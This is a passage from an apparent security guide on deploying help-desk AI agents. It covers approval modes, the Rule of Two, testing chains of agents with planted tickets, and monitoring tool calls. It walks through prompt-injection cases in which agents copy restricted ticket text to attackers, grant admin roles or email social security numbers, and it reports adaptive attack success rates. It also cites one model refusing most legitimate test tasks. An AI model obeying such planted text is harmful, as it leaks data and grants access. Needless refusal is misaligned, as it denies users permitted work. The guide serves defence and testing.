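The system property `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override`, which is false by default, can override these choices. According to Costello, when it is true, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously. Suppose an agent can look up tickets autonomously, to avoid an approval request before every read, but needs approval to update them or send email. With the property on, it could also update tickets and send email without approval.

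ServiceNow instead says in its reference page that the property makes a whole agentic workflow (a set of agents that an administrator has assembled for a job) run autonomously and overrides any tool in the workflow that would otherwise ask for approval. By this description, an agent could lose its approvals even if all its own tools were supervised. Neither description covers an agent that joins through discovery. An auditor should confirm that the value is false, set an alert for any change, and use a test instance to find out which tools still ask for approval when it is true.

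A supervised tool also needs someone available to answer its approval requests. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents capabilities* (2026) describes non-interactive runs, in which an agent that gets stuck does not ask the user for information. The document does not explain what a supervised tool does in such a run, so the auditor should start a non-interactive run and see whether the tool waits, fails or goes ahead.

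### Which mode the stock agents use

ServiceNow's documentation does not make clear which mode its ready-made agents ship with. The August 2026 page for the Record Management agent lists the tools "Create the record" and "Update the record details" without giving a mode for either. ServiceNow's *Email generator AI agent* (2026) and *Email response AI agent* (2026) both list a "Send Email" tool, also without a mode.

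The email generator needs particular attention because the agent decides whether to send a message or save a draft based on context that can include planted text. The agent is also part of a workflow that answers incoming mail. ServiceNow's *Email Intent to Action Agentic Workflow* (2025) explains that administrators can have it send replies without review for "routine or low-risk requests", so an attacker will try to write an email that looks routine.

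Some indirect evidence suggests that supervision is the default. ServiceNow's *AiAgent* reference, for developers who define agents in code, lists "copilot" as a tool's default execution mode and "autopilot" as the alternative, which probably correspond to supervised and autonomous. But the default applies only when the developer omits the setting, and a stock agent may have its own value. The complete example on the same page sets all three of its tools to "autopilot", including one that saves records, so a developer who copies it gets a tool that writes records autonomously.

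An auditor can check a particular instance in the table `sn_aia_agent_tool_m2m`, which links agents to tools and stores the mode. Every row with the value "autopilot" whose tool writes records or sends email needs a decision. Agent records are read-only by default, according to ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management* (2025), so the administrator may have to duplicate a stock agent, edit the copy and switch off the original. Chen warns in *AI Agent tools* that in Yokohama Patch 1 a duplicated agent still used the original's tools, so on older releases it is worth checking both agents after an edit.

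### Sorting actions by what they can do

ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (2026) recommends supervised mode for "sensitive or critical actions" without defining them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers a better starting point, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing an agent can finish before another independent decision. For a single action, a company can estimate this with three questions:

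1. Can staff undo it completely? They can take a role away again, but not what its holder did in the meantime.
2. How far does it reach? A change to one ticket matters less than a change to every customer's record or to someone's access rights.
3. Can anyone now read data that they could not read before? This includes people inside the company. In Costello's copying test, nothing left the platform, but the protected text reached a user who had no right to it.

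The table applies these questions to eight common actions. "Ask" means that the tool runs in supervised mode.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Reach | New readers | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a ticket's category from a menu | Yes | One ticket | None | Run |
| Read a ticket that the reporter cannot open | No, the model already has the text | One ticket | Anyone who sees the agent's later output | Ask |
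| Overwrite a ticket's description | Yes, if the platform keeps the old text | One ticket | Everyone who can open the ticket | Ask, but refuse text from a more restricted record |
| Reply to the person who filed a ticket | No | One person | That person, who may be an outsider | Ask |
| Email any other outside address | No | Whoever the agent chooses | Strangers | Refuse unless the address is on an approved list |
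| Issue a refund | Sometimes | One customer | None | Ask, but refuse more than the order's total |
| Delete records | Only from a backup | Up to a whole table | None | Ask for one record, refuse for many |
| Assign a role | Only the role itself | Everything the role opens | The new holder | Refuse |

Reading should have its own row because a later approval cannot undo it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a person approves each reply, the agent still has the sensitive records in its input and may leak them by another permitted route.

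The right setting can also depend on the task. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. Even if the supplier and amount are within the agent's limits, a person should approve the renewal because it commits the company to a new contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. Similarly, an agent may need to change several descriptions when asked to tidy up old tickets, but it has no reason to change any when asked to categorise a single ticket.

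Any such list will miss some actions, and the platform's default then applies to them. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes three settings for each tool, "Always Allow", "Always Ask" and "Always Deny", and a tool with no rule gets "Always Allow". That is convenient for harmless tools, but a new tool that sends email would also run without approval until someone noticed it. "Always Ask" is a safer default. GitLab handles failures more safely, giving an agent no tools if the service that holds the rules has a persistent error.

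### What the approver has to see

In Costello's test, a supervised update tool would have asked the administrator for permission to update INC0000002. An administrator who had just asked for something to be done with INC0000002 might well have agreed. To make a real decision, the administrator needed to see the original request, the text that led to the action and the person who wrote that text:

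```
You asked for:     a category for INC0000002
The agent wants:   to overwrite the description of INC0000002
New text:          the full description of INC0000001
Prompted by:       the current description of INC0000002
Written by:        the reporter of INC0000002
Who can read it:   the reporter, who cannot open INC0000001
```

The first two lines do not match, and the last line shows who benefits. Ordinary software should fill in all six lines from the platform's records, because a model writing the explanation may repeat the attacker's. The approval should cover only the exact action on the screen, so that an agent cannot get consent for one recipient and then write to another.

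The pages on ServiceNow's modes do not describe a screen like this. The form for a record operation lets an administrator write the messages users see while the tool runs and after it finishes, but it has no field for the approval question. ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* describes a supervised flow that pauses while a support user reviews the AI-generated conversation. The reviewer sees more than a yes-or-no box but still has to work out which sentence in the conversation came from a stranger. An auditor should trigger one approval for each supervised tool and check which of the six items appear.

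Another weakness is that the person asked for approval is usually the user who started the agent. That user is available and knows what they requested, but wants the task finished. For refunds and restricted records, a second person who did not start the agent is a better judge.

### When people approve too much

Someone who sees the same question all day may stop reading it, and supervised mode depends on avoiding this approval fatigue. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of design guidelines for agents, acknowledges that a design that follows its advice can still fail because of "a user blindly confirming" a warning. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, writes of shifting the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Both are practitioners' judgements, and Meta doesn't report how often users confirm blindly.

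The workload alone makes the concern plausible. Suppose the invented company receives 300 tickets a day and its agents make two changes to each. If every change needs approval, staff will get 600 requests a day. Spending a minute on each would take ten hours, so they will not read them properly.

Even careful people can approve a misleading request if it looks like normal work. While investigating BodySnatcher, Costello wrote a message that would reach a human support worker under an administrator's name. In it, he asked the worker to create an account for a contractor and gave the attacker's email address. He does not report that anyone complied, but nothing in the message would trigger a filter or make a tired employee suspicious. The only false detail was the sender, whom the platform itself identified as the administrator.

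Even a good approver, like a filter, will probably let something through if the attacker plants enough tickets. But a person who refuses an action knows that something is wrong, so the platform should send each refusal to the security team and hold other tickets from the same reporter.

A company can check how carefully its staff review approval requests. It can search the log for approvals given within a second or two, and it can occasionally insert harmless but clearly wrong requests and count how many staff accept. If they accept many, the company should ask for fewer approvals, because a reminder to be careful will not reduce the workload.

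In its guidance on run modes for an agent that handles operational incidents, Microsoft recommends that administrators start with review, watch for two to four weeks, and then let the agent act alone on the patterns they consistently approve. This is a good way to find out which approval requests are routine. It is weaker evidence of safety, since an attacker may not have tried anything in those weeks and the consistent approvals may reflect reviewer fatigue. The company should release an action from review only if the answers to the three questions about undoing, reach and readers are also satisfactory.

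### Keep agents away from the approval record

In Lisichkin's test of the google/adk-python setup, the hijacked agent could forge a record of reviews. Google replied that a maintainer still had to merge the code, but this step is a weaker safeguard if the maintainer relies on the forged reviews.

Approvals must therefore be stored where no agent can write, under an account no agent can use. Some products are designed to involve agents in approvals. With ServiceNow's *Platform Approval assistance AI agent*, users approve or reject pending requests by typing in a chat, which saves managers from opening many pages. ServiceNow's *Approval assistance AI agent* lists a tool called "Approval Processor". If such an agent shares a team with one that reads outsiders' text, planted text might get it to approve something in the manager's name. The company should keep the approval agent in its own team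 and prevent it from approving requests that other agents have raised.

### Controls that refuse without asking

A company can block some actions outright, so that they never depend on a tired approver. The block must run in ordinary software. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) describe a refund agent whose standing instructions forbid refunds above the order total. They call such instructions soft constraints because planted text or a new model version can defeat them, so they check the amount outside the model.

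Even then, the check has to examine the right thing. Their sample code blocks a database update to an order unless the command contains the text "149.00", the order's value. A command that set the refund to 10000.00 and included "149.00" in a comment would pass. The principle holds, and this is demonstration code, but a production version should read the refund amount as a number and compare it with the order's total.

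*Outbound allow-lists.* An allow-list names the addresses that agents may contact, and the software blocks all others. For email, Meta suggests limiting an agent to trusted recipients or having a person check the draft. For web requests, it suggests that an agent open only addresses returned by a trusted source, never ones it constructed itself, because those can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. Saboo and Dong go further for code that an agent writes, running it in an isolated environment with no network connection. An allow-list needs maintenance, since ForcedLeak got past Salesforce's through an approved domain that had expired. It also needs to be narrow, because allowing a public file-sharing service lets agents send data to any attacker with an account there.

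*Role assignment.* Agents that read text from outsiders, and any agents they can reach, should not be able to grant access rights. Removing an "assign role" tool may not be enough to prevent this. In BodySnatcher, the Record Management agent created an administrator by using its general record-creation tool to add a row to the table that links users to roles. The company should restrict each write tool to named tables and use role masks so that no agent inherits the right to change roles. Staff can still grant roles through the usual request form, which takes little time because most companies grant roles far less often than they categorise tickets.

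### The Rule of Two

Meta's guideline turns this kind of refusal into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy input;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should run only under the supervision of a person or another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that a spam message could trick into leaking its owner's emails. The developer can remove [A] by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, [B] by giving it no access to real data, or [C] by restricting whom it can write to.

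The rule is easy to apply, and it catches the invented company's sales assistant at once. Limiting that agent to email drafts removes [C].

Counting these properties for each agent is less reliable when several agents work together. In Costello's test, the categorising agent had [A] and [B], because it read a stranger's ticket and could read restricted ones. The Record Management agent had [B] and [C]. An auditor who checked each agent separately would pass both, although together they had all three properties. The count has to include every agent on the path from an outsider's text to a tool that could do harm.

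Meta also allows an agent to get around the limit by starting a new session with an empty context. A handover between agents can look like a new session even when it carries planted text into the new conversation. A new session protects the company only if nothing an outsider could have written is carried into it.

The third property is also very broad. Even setting a category counts as a change, so a triage agent has all three properties if it reads strangers' tickets, can open restricted ones and saves a category. Read literally, the rule would require a person to review every ticket. Meta is more flexible in its examples, where it accepts limits on a tool as enough to satisfy the rule, and a tool that can only choose from eight categories is tightly limited. The table of actions makes this distinction.

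Evoke Security objects that the version with [A] and [B] often amounts to asking the user. Meta partly concedes this, noting that a person in the loop can be "disruptive or ineffective" for background work, and hopes that other agents may one day do the supervising. He and colleagues' tests of automatic permission reviewers give little support for this hope so far.

### How much automation is left

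In his AdExchanger interview, Costello conceded that keeping a person in the loop would undercut the automation customers are paying for. ServiceNow claims, according to TechTarget, that its agents already handle more than 90% of its own employees' IT requests, 99% faster than a person would. A company that put every tool in supervised mode would lose most of such a gain.

Approvals don't have to take much time, because few help desk actions raise concerns under the three questions. Suppose that 15 of the invented company's 300 daily tickets require reading someone else's record or changing a description. At a minute each, approvals would take 15 minutes a day, compared with ten hours if every change needed one. Staff are also likely to read the requests if they see only 15 a day. The company can check the real number in its logs before it decides.

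This answer is convincing for triage, but it fails when the sensitive action is the agent's main job. An agent that answers customers' emails has to send email, and an agent that handles returns has to issue refunds. For these agents, the company can narrow the action so that a person doesn't have to approve every case. The email agent could send fixed replies, with only a ticket number and a status filled in by software, to the address already on the customer's record, and leave anything else as a draft. The returns agent could refund small amounts to the original payment method once the warehouse has scanned the parcel, because a stranger's text cannot produce that scan.

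When an agent runs overnight, nobody is available to approve its actions. It can finish the harmless steps and queue the others for approval in the morning, with the same six items on each request. If the queue is long every morning, the company has either required approval for too many actions or given the agent work that staff should do.

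## Test a chain of agents and read the results

The limits, approvals and blocks from the earlier steps are set in different parts of a platform's configuration, and one wrong setting can undo several of them. A company can check that they work together by attacking a copy of its agents with planted text. The test measures the attack's success rate, and a rate that looks negligible for one request can make a leak likely over a week of requests.

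### Run the test

1. Copy the deployment with its real settings, including the ones nobody chose. These include the agent teams, each tool's execution mode, the injection filter's mode and the exact model behind each agent. Clone the instance in use, since a new one may have different defaults. Replace customer data with invented records, and send outgoing mail to a test mailbox.
2. Put a harmless marker, such as `heron-58213`, in a record that a low-privileged test user cannot open. Use a new marker for each run, so that a leftover from one run can't count in the next.
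3. Sign in as the low-privileged user and plant the test text through the real form, mailbox or import. The text should ask for the protected record's contents to go somewhere this user can read.
4. Sign in as a privileged user and make the requests that staff make every day, such as categorising a ticket or summarising the queue.
5. Wait for triggers and scheduled agents to finish. Then look for the marker in everything the low-privileged user can open, in the test mailbox and in the log of any outside server named in the planted text.
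6. Count the run as a success for the attacker only if the marker is there. Restore the copy and start again.

The agent's reply is a poor guide to what it did. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) describes "covert" injections, in which the agent carries out the attacker's instruction, then returns to the user's task and gives a final answer that shows no sign of the attack. Using another model to judge the runs adds uncertainty. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, a model judged 19.6% of the attacked runs compromised, compared with 15.4% under a fixed rule.

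Searching for the exact marker can miss a leak too, because an agent could write the marker backwards or reveal a fact about the protected record through its choice of category. The tester should therefore also compare what the low-privileged user can see after an attacked run and after a clean run. For an attack that assigns a role, the tester should check the table of roles.

Two control tests show whether a low attack success rate is evidence of resistance. In one, the tester makes the usual requests with no planted text and checks that the agents complete them, because a filter can lower the success rate by blocking legitimate work along with attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags, blocked most attacks, but the agent behind it finished only 16.19%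 of its users' tasks. In the other control, the administrator directly asks the agents to copy the marker into the test user's ticket. If they can't, their failure to do it for an attacker is little evidence of resistance.

Supervised tools need two sets of runs, one in which the tester approves every request and one in which the tester refuses them all. The first set shows what would happen if the approver approved requests without reading them.

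It also helps to record how far each run got. The invented company might see these results from 1,000 runs:

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Triage agent reads the planted text | 1,000 |
| Triage agent asks another agent to act on it | 80 |
| Records agent tries to write the marker into the test user's ticket | 75 |
| Platform allows the write, and the test user can read the marker | 4 |

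The agents obeyed the planted text in 75 runs, but only four of those runs leaked data, a success rate of 0.4%. Only the narrow permission on the description field stopped the other leaks. If all four came from one workflow that an administrator forgot to restrict, the company can fix this by restricting that workflow. Widening the permission again would raise the success rate to 7.5%, even with the same models.

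### OMNI-LEAK, a test of this kind

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a small system they had designed. An orchestrator answered questions about a company's staff with the help of a database agent, which wrote SQL queries, and an email agent. A public table listed employees' departments, and a private one held their social security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only when a privileged user was asking, so an attacker could not get the numbers by questioning it directly.

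The attacker instead planted text in a department name in the public table. When a privileged user asked which department someone worked in, the database agent read the text and fetched the social security numbers. It then told the orchestrator to have them sent to an outside address, and the email agent sent them.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in two versions. One version contained the exact query for the private table, and the other assumed the attacker knew nothing about the database. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three sizes of database, and repeated each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address, so a leak to the wrong address counted as a failure. They dropped two smaller models that couldn't handle simple requests.

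The table gives the average number of requests the attacker had to wait for before a leak. The ranges cover the three database sizes.

| Model used for every agent | Attacker knows the private table | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | One leak in 1,500 runs | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

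Hiding the database's structure helped only a little, and the form of the attack mattered more. On the medium-sized database, when the attacker knew the private table and the text presented the leak as a step that had to come first, GPT-4.1 leaked once in nine requests. It never leaked in 150 runs when the text demanded a fixed output format, so a tester who tried only that wording would have missed the leak.

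The strongest model did not protect the system when it relied on a weaker one. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the other agents, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 requests. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the text that reached the orchestrator did not look suspicious. With the models swapped, four of the six conditions produced no leaks, and the worst produced one in 84 requests. A company that uses a cheaper model for the agents that read records therefore has to test that combination, because a test of the orchestrator alone would miss the problem.

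Claude Sonnet 4 leaked nothing by email, but it did leak data in a version of the system without the email agent, where the planted text asked for the numbers to go into a public table that the attacker could read. It leaked about once in ten requests when the text contained the exact query, and once in 78 to 500 when it did not. Naik and colleagues suspect that training against phishing had made the model wary of unfamiliar email addresses, but they did not test this. Costello's ticket attack also copied data inside the platform, so a test that checks only outgoing email would miss the best-documented attack on a help desk.

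The tests used models from 2025, ten handwritten attacks and a system with no injection filter and no person approving the emails. The rates therefore don't apply to any particular help desk, but the same method can be used to test one.

### From a success rate to the chance of a leak

If each read of the planted text has the same probability *p* of causing a leak, and reads are independent of one another, the chance of at least one leak in *n* reads is:

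*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Naik and colleagues warn that a rate of 1 in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days. If each person makes one request a day, the company makes 500 requests in that time, and the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per read | 10 reads | 50 reads | 500 reads | 5,000 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 35% | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
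| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | 2% | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

The attacker does not have to act between reads. *AgentCanary* (2026), another test framework, makes the same point about shared web pages and documents, where one planted text can affect many later runs and several agents.

The example of 100 employees should count only requests from privileged users, because only those can expose the private table. If ten of the 100 employees have privileged access, they make 50 requests in five days, and the chance of a leak falls to about 10%.

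The rate of 1 in 500 is also uncertain, because it matches o4-mini's result on the smallest database, where only one attack succeeded. The usual 95% confidence interval for one success in 500 runs is about 0.005% to 1.1%, so the five-day chance could be anywhere from 2.5% to more than 99%. If all of o4-mini's 3,000 runs count, the rate is 1 in 3,000 and the five-day chance is 15%.

The formula also treats an average rate as though it applied to every planted text. Suppose a test of many texts gives an average success rate of 4.2%. If every text works on 4.2% of reads, one text that agents read 50 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If instead 4.2% of the texts work every time and the others never do, one text has only a 4.2% chance, however often agents read it, but an attacker who files 50 different tickets has an 88% chance that at least one works. The tester can tell these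 cases apart by running each text many times and listing the rates separately.

Published figures fall between the two. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an article in The Decoder, reports that in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The formula therefore gives a cautious estimate, which suits a decision about protected records, but a company shouldn't quote the result as a forecast.

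### What zero successes can rule out

A test with no successes still leaves room for a positive rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 / *n*

| Runs without a success | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of a leak in 500 reads at that rate |
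|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99% |
| 129 | 2.3% | Over 99% |
| 949 | 0.3% | 79% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 leaked no data by email in 3,000 runs, which is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 0.1%. The company of 100 could not ignore that rate if everyone in it had access to the private data. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

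Very small tests reveal little about whether a chain of agents is secure. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports an attack on a root agent with several sub-agents that failed in all five trials, but succeeded in three of five when the testers repeated the same prompt up to 15 times per trial.

Small tests also may not show whether a new setting helped. Suppose the attack succeeds in four of 100 runs before a change and two of 100 afterwards. The 95% intervals are about 1–10% and 0–7%, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. The company needs more runs, or it can measure an earlier stage of the attack that succeeds more often, such as the triage agent asking another agent to act on the planted text.

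Even 3,000 clean runs cover only the texts in the test. Naik and colleagues used 20 texts, counting both versions of each attack, and repeating them cannot show how the agents would respond to a new one.

### Fourteen routes and four defences

The reduction from 31.2% to 4.2% in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* shows how a defence can look stronger than its test can establish. In the study, an orchestrator assigned work on financial documents to five other agents, which retrieved company filings, ran code, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. The researchers tried 50 planted texts on each of 14 routes, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three models. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

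They then added four defences, singly and together:

| Defence | Text typed by a user | Tool output | Messages between agents | Manipulation of the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on everything entering or leaving an agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited to each agent's role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
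| Detection of unusual traffic between agents | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

A planted ticket enters as tool output, and the checks at each agent's boundary provided most of the protection against attacks by that route. The checks combine a fixed message format, a length limit and a classifier that looks for instructions. The study doesn't report what each contributed, so much of the gain may come from the classifier, which an attacker can try to get past by rewording. The classifier also raised false alarms 2.3% of the time, or about 14 a day if the invented company's agents exchanged 600 messages daily.

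Message signing had the largest effect in its own column and no effect on attacks through tool output. Like the sender's name in Lee and Tiwari's test, a signature identifies the triage agent but not the author of the ticket, so only the record of origin could have helped against Costello's text. Limiting tools by role stopped every out-of-scope tool call, according to the researchers, but 34% of the attacks through tool output still worked.

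Averaging the last row over the 14 routes gives about 3.2%, which doesn't match the headline figure, although the same calculation on the first row gives the reported 31%. The percentages in the last row also don't correspond to whole numbers of successes. For example, 1.2% of 200 messages between agents would be 2.4 attacks. The difference in the average hardly matters to a defender, since 50 reads at 3.2% still give an 80% chance of at least one success.

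The choice of texts matters more. The researchers rewrote failed texts to get past the agents' standing instructions, but they don't describe doing this against the four defences. They acknowledge that attackers who adapt may do better. The models date from 2024, so the starting rates are probably too high for a current product. The final rate may be too low for a determined attacker, and no simple adjustment corrects both errors.

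### Attackers who adapt

Testing with a fixed list of attacks shows only how well a system resists those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two common prompt-based defences on the AgentDojo benchmark. One marks which text is trusted, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated attacker that searched for better wording succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

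In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent revised its approach over hundreds of rounds against nine set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A company can use such a filter for a password or an account number, but protected tickets contain ordinary sentences that a filter can't easily recognise. If the company uses a filter, the tester should choose markers that aren't on its list of secrets. Otherwise, the filter will block the markers and pass the test without protecting the tickets.

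An auditor can imitate an adaptive attacker on a small scale. After each failed attempt, a person or a strong model looks at how far the injected text got and rewrites it, for perhaps 15 rounds. The report should state the number of attempts alongside the success rate. After a fix, the auditor needs to test new texts as well as the old ones, because the fix may have blocked only the old wording.

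Thousands of successful attacks may be rewordings of a few tricks. Help Net Security describes two automated tools that attacked the same small model. Researchers then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks, and the version trained on 7,132 attacks was easier to hijack than the version trained on 4,282. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the first in 19 of 40 tasks and the second in 11. The test was small and used tasks already known to be weak spots, but it gives a reason to sort attacks by technique. For the help desk, useful groups are false preconditions, appeals to company policy, fake error reports and claims that the user's task is already finished.

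### Results on models from late 2026

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tested whether the newest models had solved the problem of prompt injection. It used 100 scenarios in which the attacker wanted an ordinary action unrelated to the user's request. In one, a user booked a tutoring session, and the booking result contained an instruction to record someone's blood pressure. Using ordinary actions tests whether a model follows the user's instructions separately from whether it recognises harm.

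Sixteen attacking agents, working in pairs, proposed texts, saw how the target responded and shared notes. Together they could try 320 times per scenario.

| Target model | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | After all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

The attacking agents in these runs used Gemini 4 Argon. When they used Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, the target, also Gemini 4 Argon, resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. By the rule above, 100 clean scenarios rule out a failure rate over 3%, but only against that weaker attacker. The stronger one broke 13 scenarios. An audit that uses an old model to write its attacks can therefore be misleading even if it includes thousands of runs.

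These conditions favoured the attackers, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's protections outside the model and gave the attackers a score after every attempt. An attacker who can only file tickets sees much less, though a patient one could practise on their own copy of the same product. In a smaller test with Google's protections outside the model switched on, an adaptive attacker using GLM-5.3 succeeded in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts. An existing open-source attack tool succeeded in two.

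A model's result on a public scoreboard can differ greatly from its result in another test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers in Gray Swan's tests compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Kurakin and colleagues broke the same Gemini model in 34% of scenarios with 320 attempts. The two tests also used different scenarios and attackers. For a buyer, the ranking is more useful than the percentage. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's own figures, in which attackers compromised Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time.

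The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th.

Few tests put recent models into a chain. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) split AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacks on each model. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. The researchers put the upper limit for GPT-5.5 at 0.4%, using a slightly more cautious interval than the rule above, and warn that the attacks came from a fixed benchmark. A score of zero on one list of attacks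 doesn't carry over to a different kind of handover. In He and colleagues' tests, an agent running GPT-5.5 started a server for an attacker after another agent delegated the request to it.

Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 legitimate tasks when no attack was present, possibly because it associated the well-known benchmark with attacks. An auditor should make test tickets look like ordinary ones, or the agents may behave more cautiously in the test than in normal use.

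Peters-Gill and colleagues gave every agent its own CaMeL protection, a design in which the planning model never reads untrusted text. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still worked, one agent had put untrusted text into the instructions it sent to another, whose planner treated it as a user's request. An auditor who tested each agent separately would have missed these failures.

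They then changed the handover so that text from tools travelled separately from instructions and never reached the receiving planner. No attack succeeded in the same benchmark. They also tried CaMeL with GPT-5.2 in the layout from OMNI-LEAK and saw no leaks, but they ran only five trials, so by the rule above the true leak rate could be as high as 45%. The design is a much better reason than those five trials to expect the attack to fail.

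A company should repeat its test whenever it changes a model, upgrades the platform or adds an agent to a team. A newer or larger model is not always safer. In *INFUSE*, attackers compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%. A weekly set of 300 runs is small enough to automate. If no attack succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, so the company can use the weekly set to catch an update that has broken a control, but not to replace the full test.

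## Monitor running agents and respond to a compromise

Planted text that nobody tried in testing can still work on a live system, so a company also has to monitor its agents in use. The most useful sign of an attack is a mismatch between the task someone requested and the tools the agents used. Costello writes for AppOmni that a reviewer can usually spot this mismatch fairly quickly. He also advises monitoring what agents send one another during a task.

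### Compare the task with the tools

Suppose an administrator at the invented company asks the assistant to categorise two tickets. The first is an ordinary ticket, and its log looks like this:

```
Request: categorise INC0000007
09:14:02  triage agent   read_ticket    INC0000007
09:14:06  records agent  update_ticket  INC0000007  category
```

The second contains Costello's planted text:

```
Request: categorise INC0000002
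09:31:10  triage agent   read_ticket    INC0000002
09:31:14  records agent  read_ticket    INC0000001
09:31:19  records agent  update_ticket  INC0000002  description
09:31:23  records agent  update_ticket  INC0000002  category
```

Both tasks used the same two tools, so a monitor that compares only tool names would miss the attack. The second task opened a ticket the administrator never mentioned and changed a field unrelated to categorising. It also saved a category at the end, so the administrator saw a finished job. For a request this common, the company can write the rule by hand, allowing the agent only to read the named ticket and set its category.

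Staff also make requests that nobody has written a rule for. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) used a language model to write the rules. The model gets only the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have written. It lists the tools the task needs, any values the request fixes (such as a recipient) and any order the calls must follow. Ordinary code then checks each call against this plan.

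Shavit replayed logged runs from AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, and counted an attack as stopped if the check flagged its first malicious call. These are the results on 76 tasks that played no part in designing the check:

| What the check compares | Attacks that got through | Legitimate tasks with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.7% | None |
| Tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and values | 5.5% | 32.9% |
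| Tools, values and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

Many false alarms came from harmless lookups. When Shavit let agents read the user's own data unchecked, the version that compares tools and values still stopped as many attacks at the harmful step, and it raised an alarm on 25.4% of legitimate tasks. At that rate, the invented company's 300 daily tickets would produce about 76 false alarms. The actual number should be lower because help-desk requests vary less than the benchmark's tasks.

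The exemption for lookups suits a personal assistant better than a help desk. An administrator's "own" data includes every restricted ticket, and a hijacked agent can leak a fact from one through the category it chooses. The read is the only step that would look suspicious, so a help desk should keep checking reads of restricted tickets.

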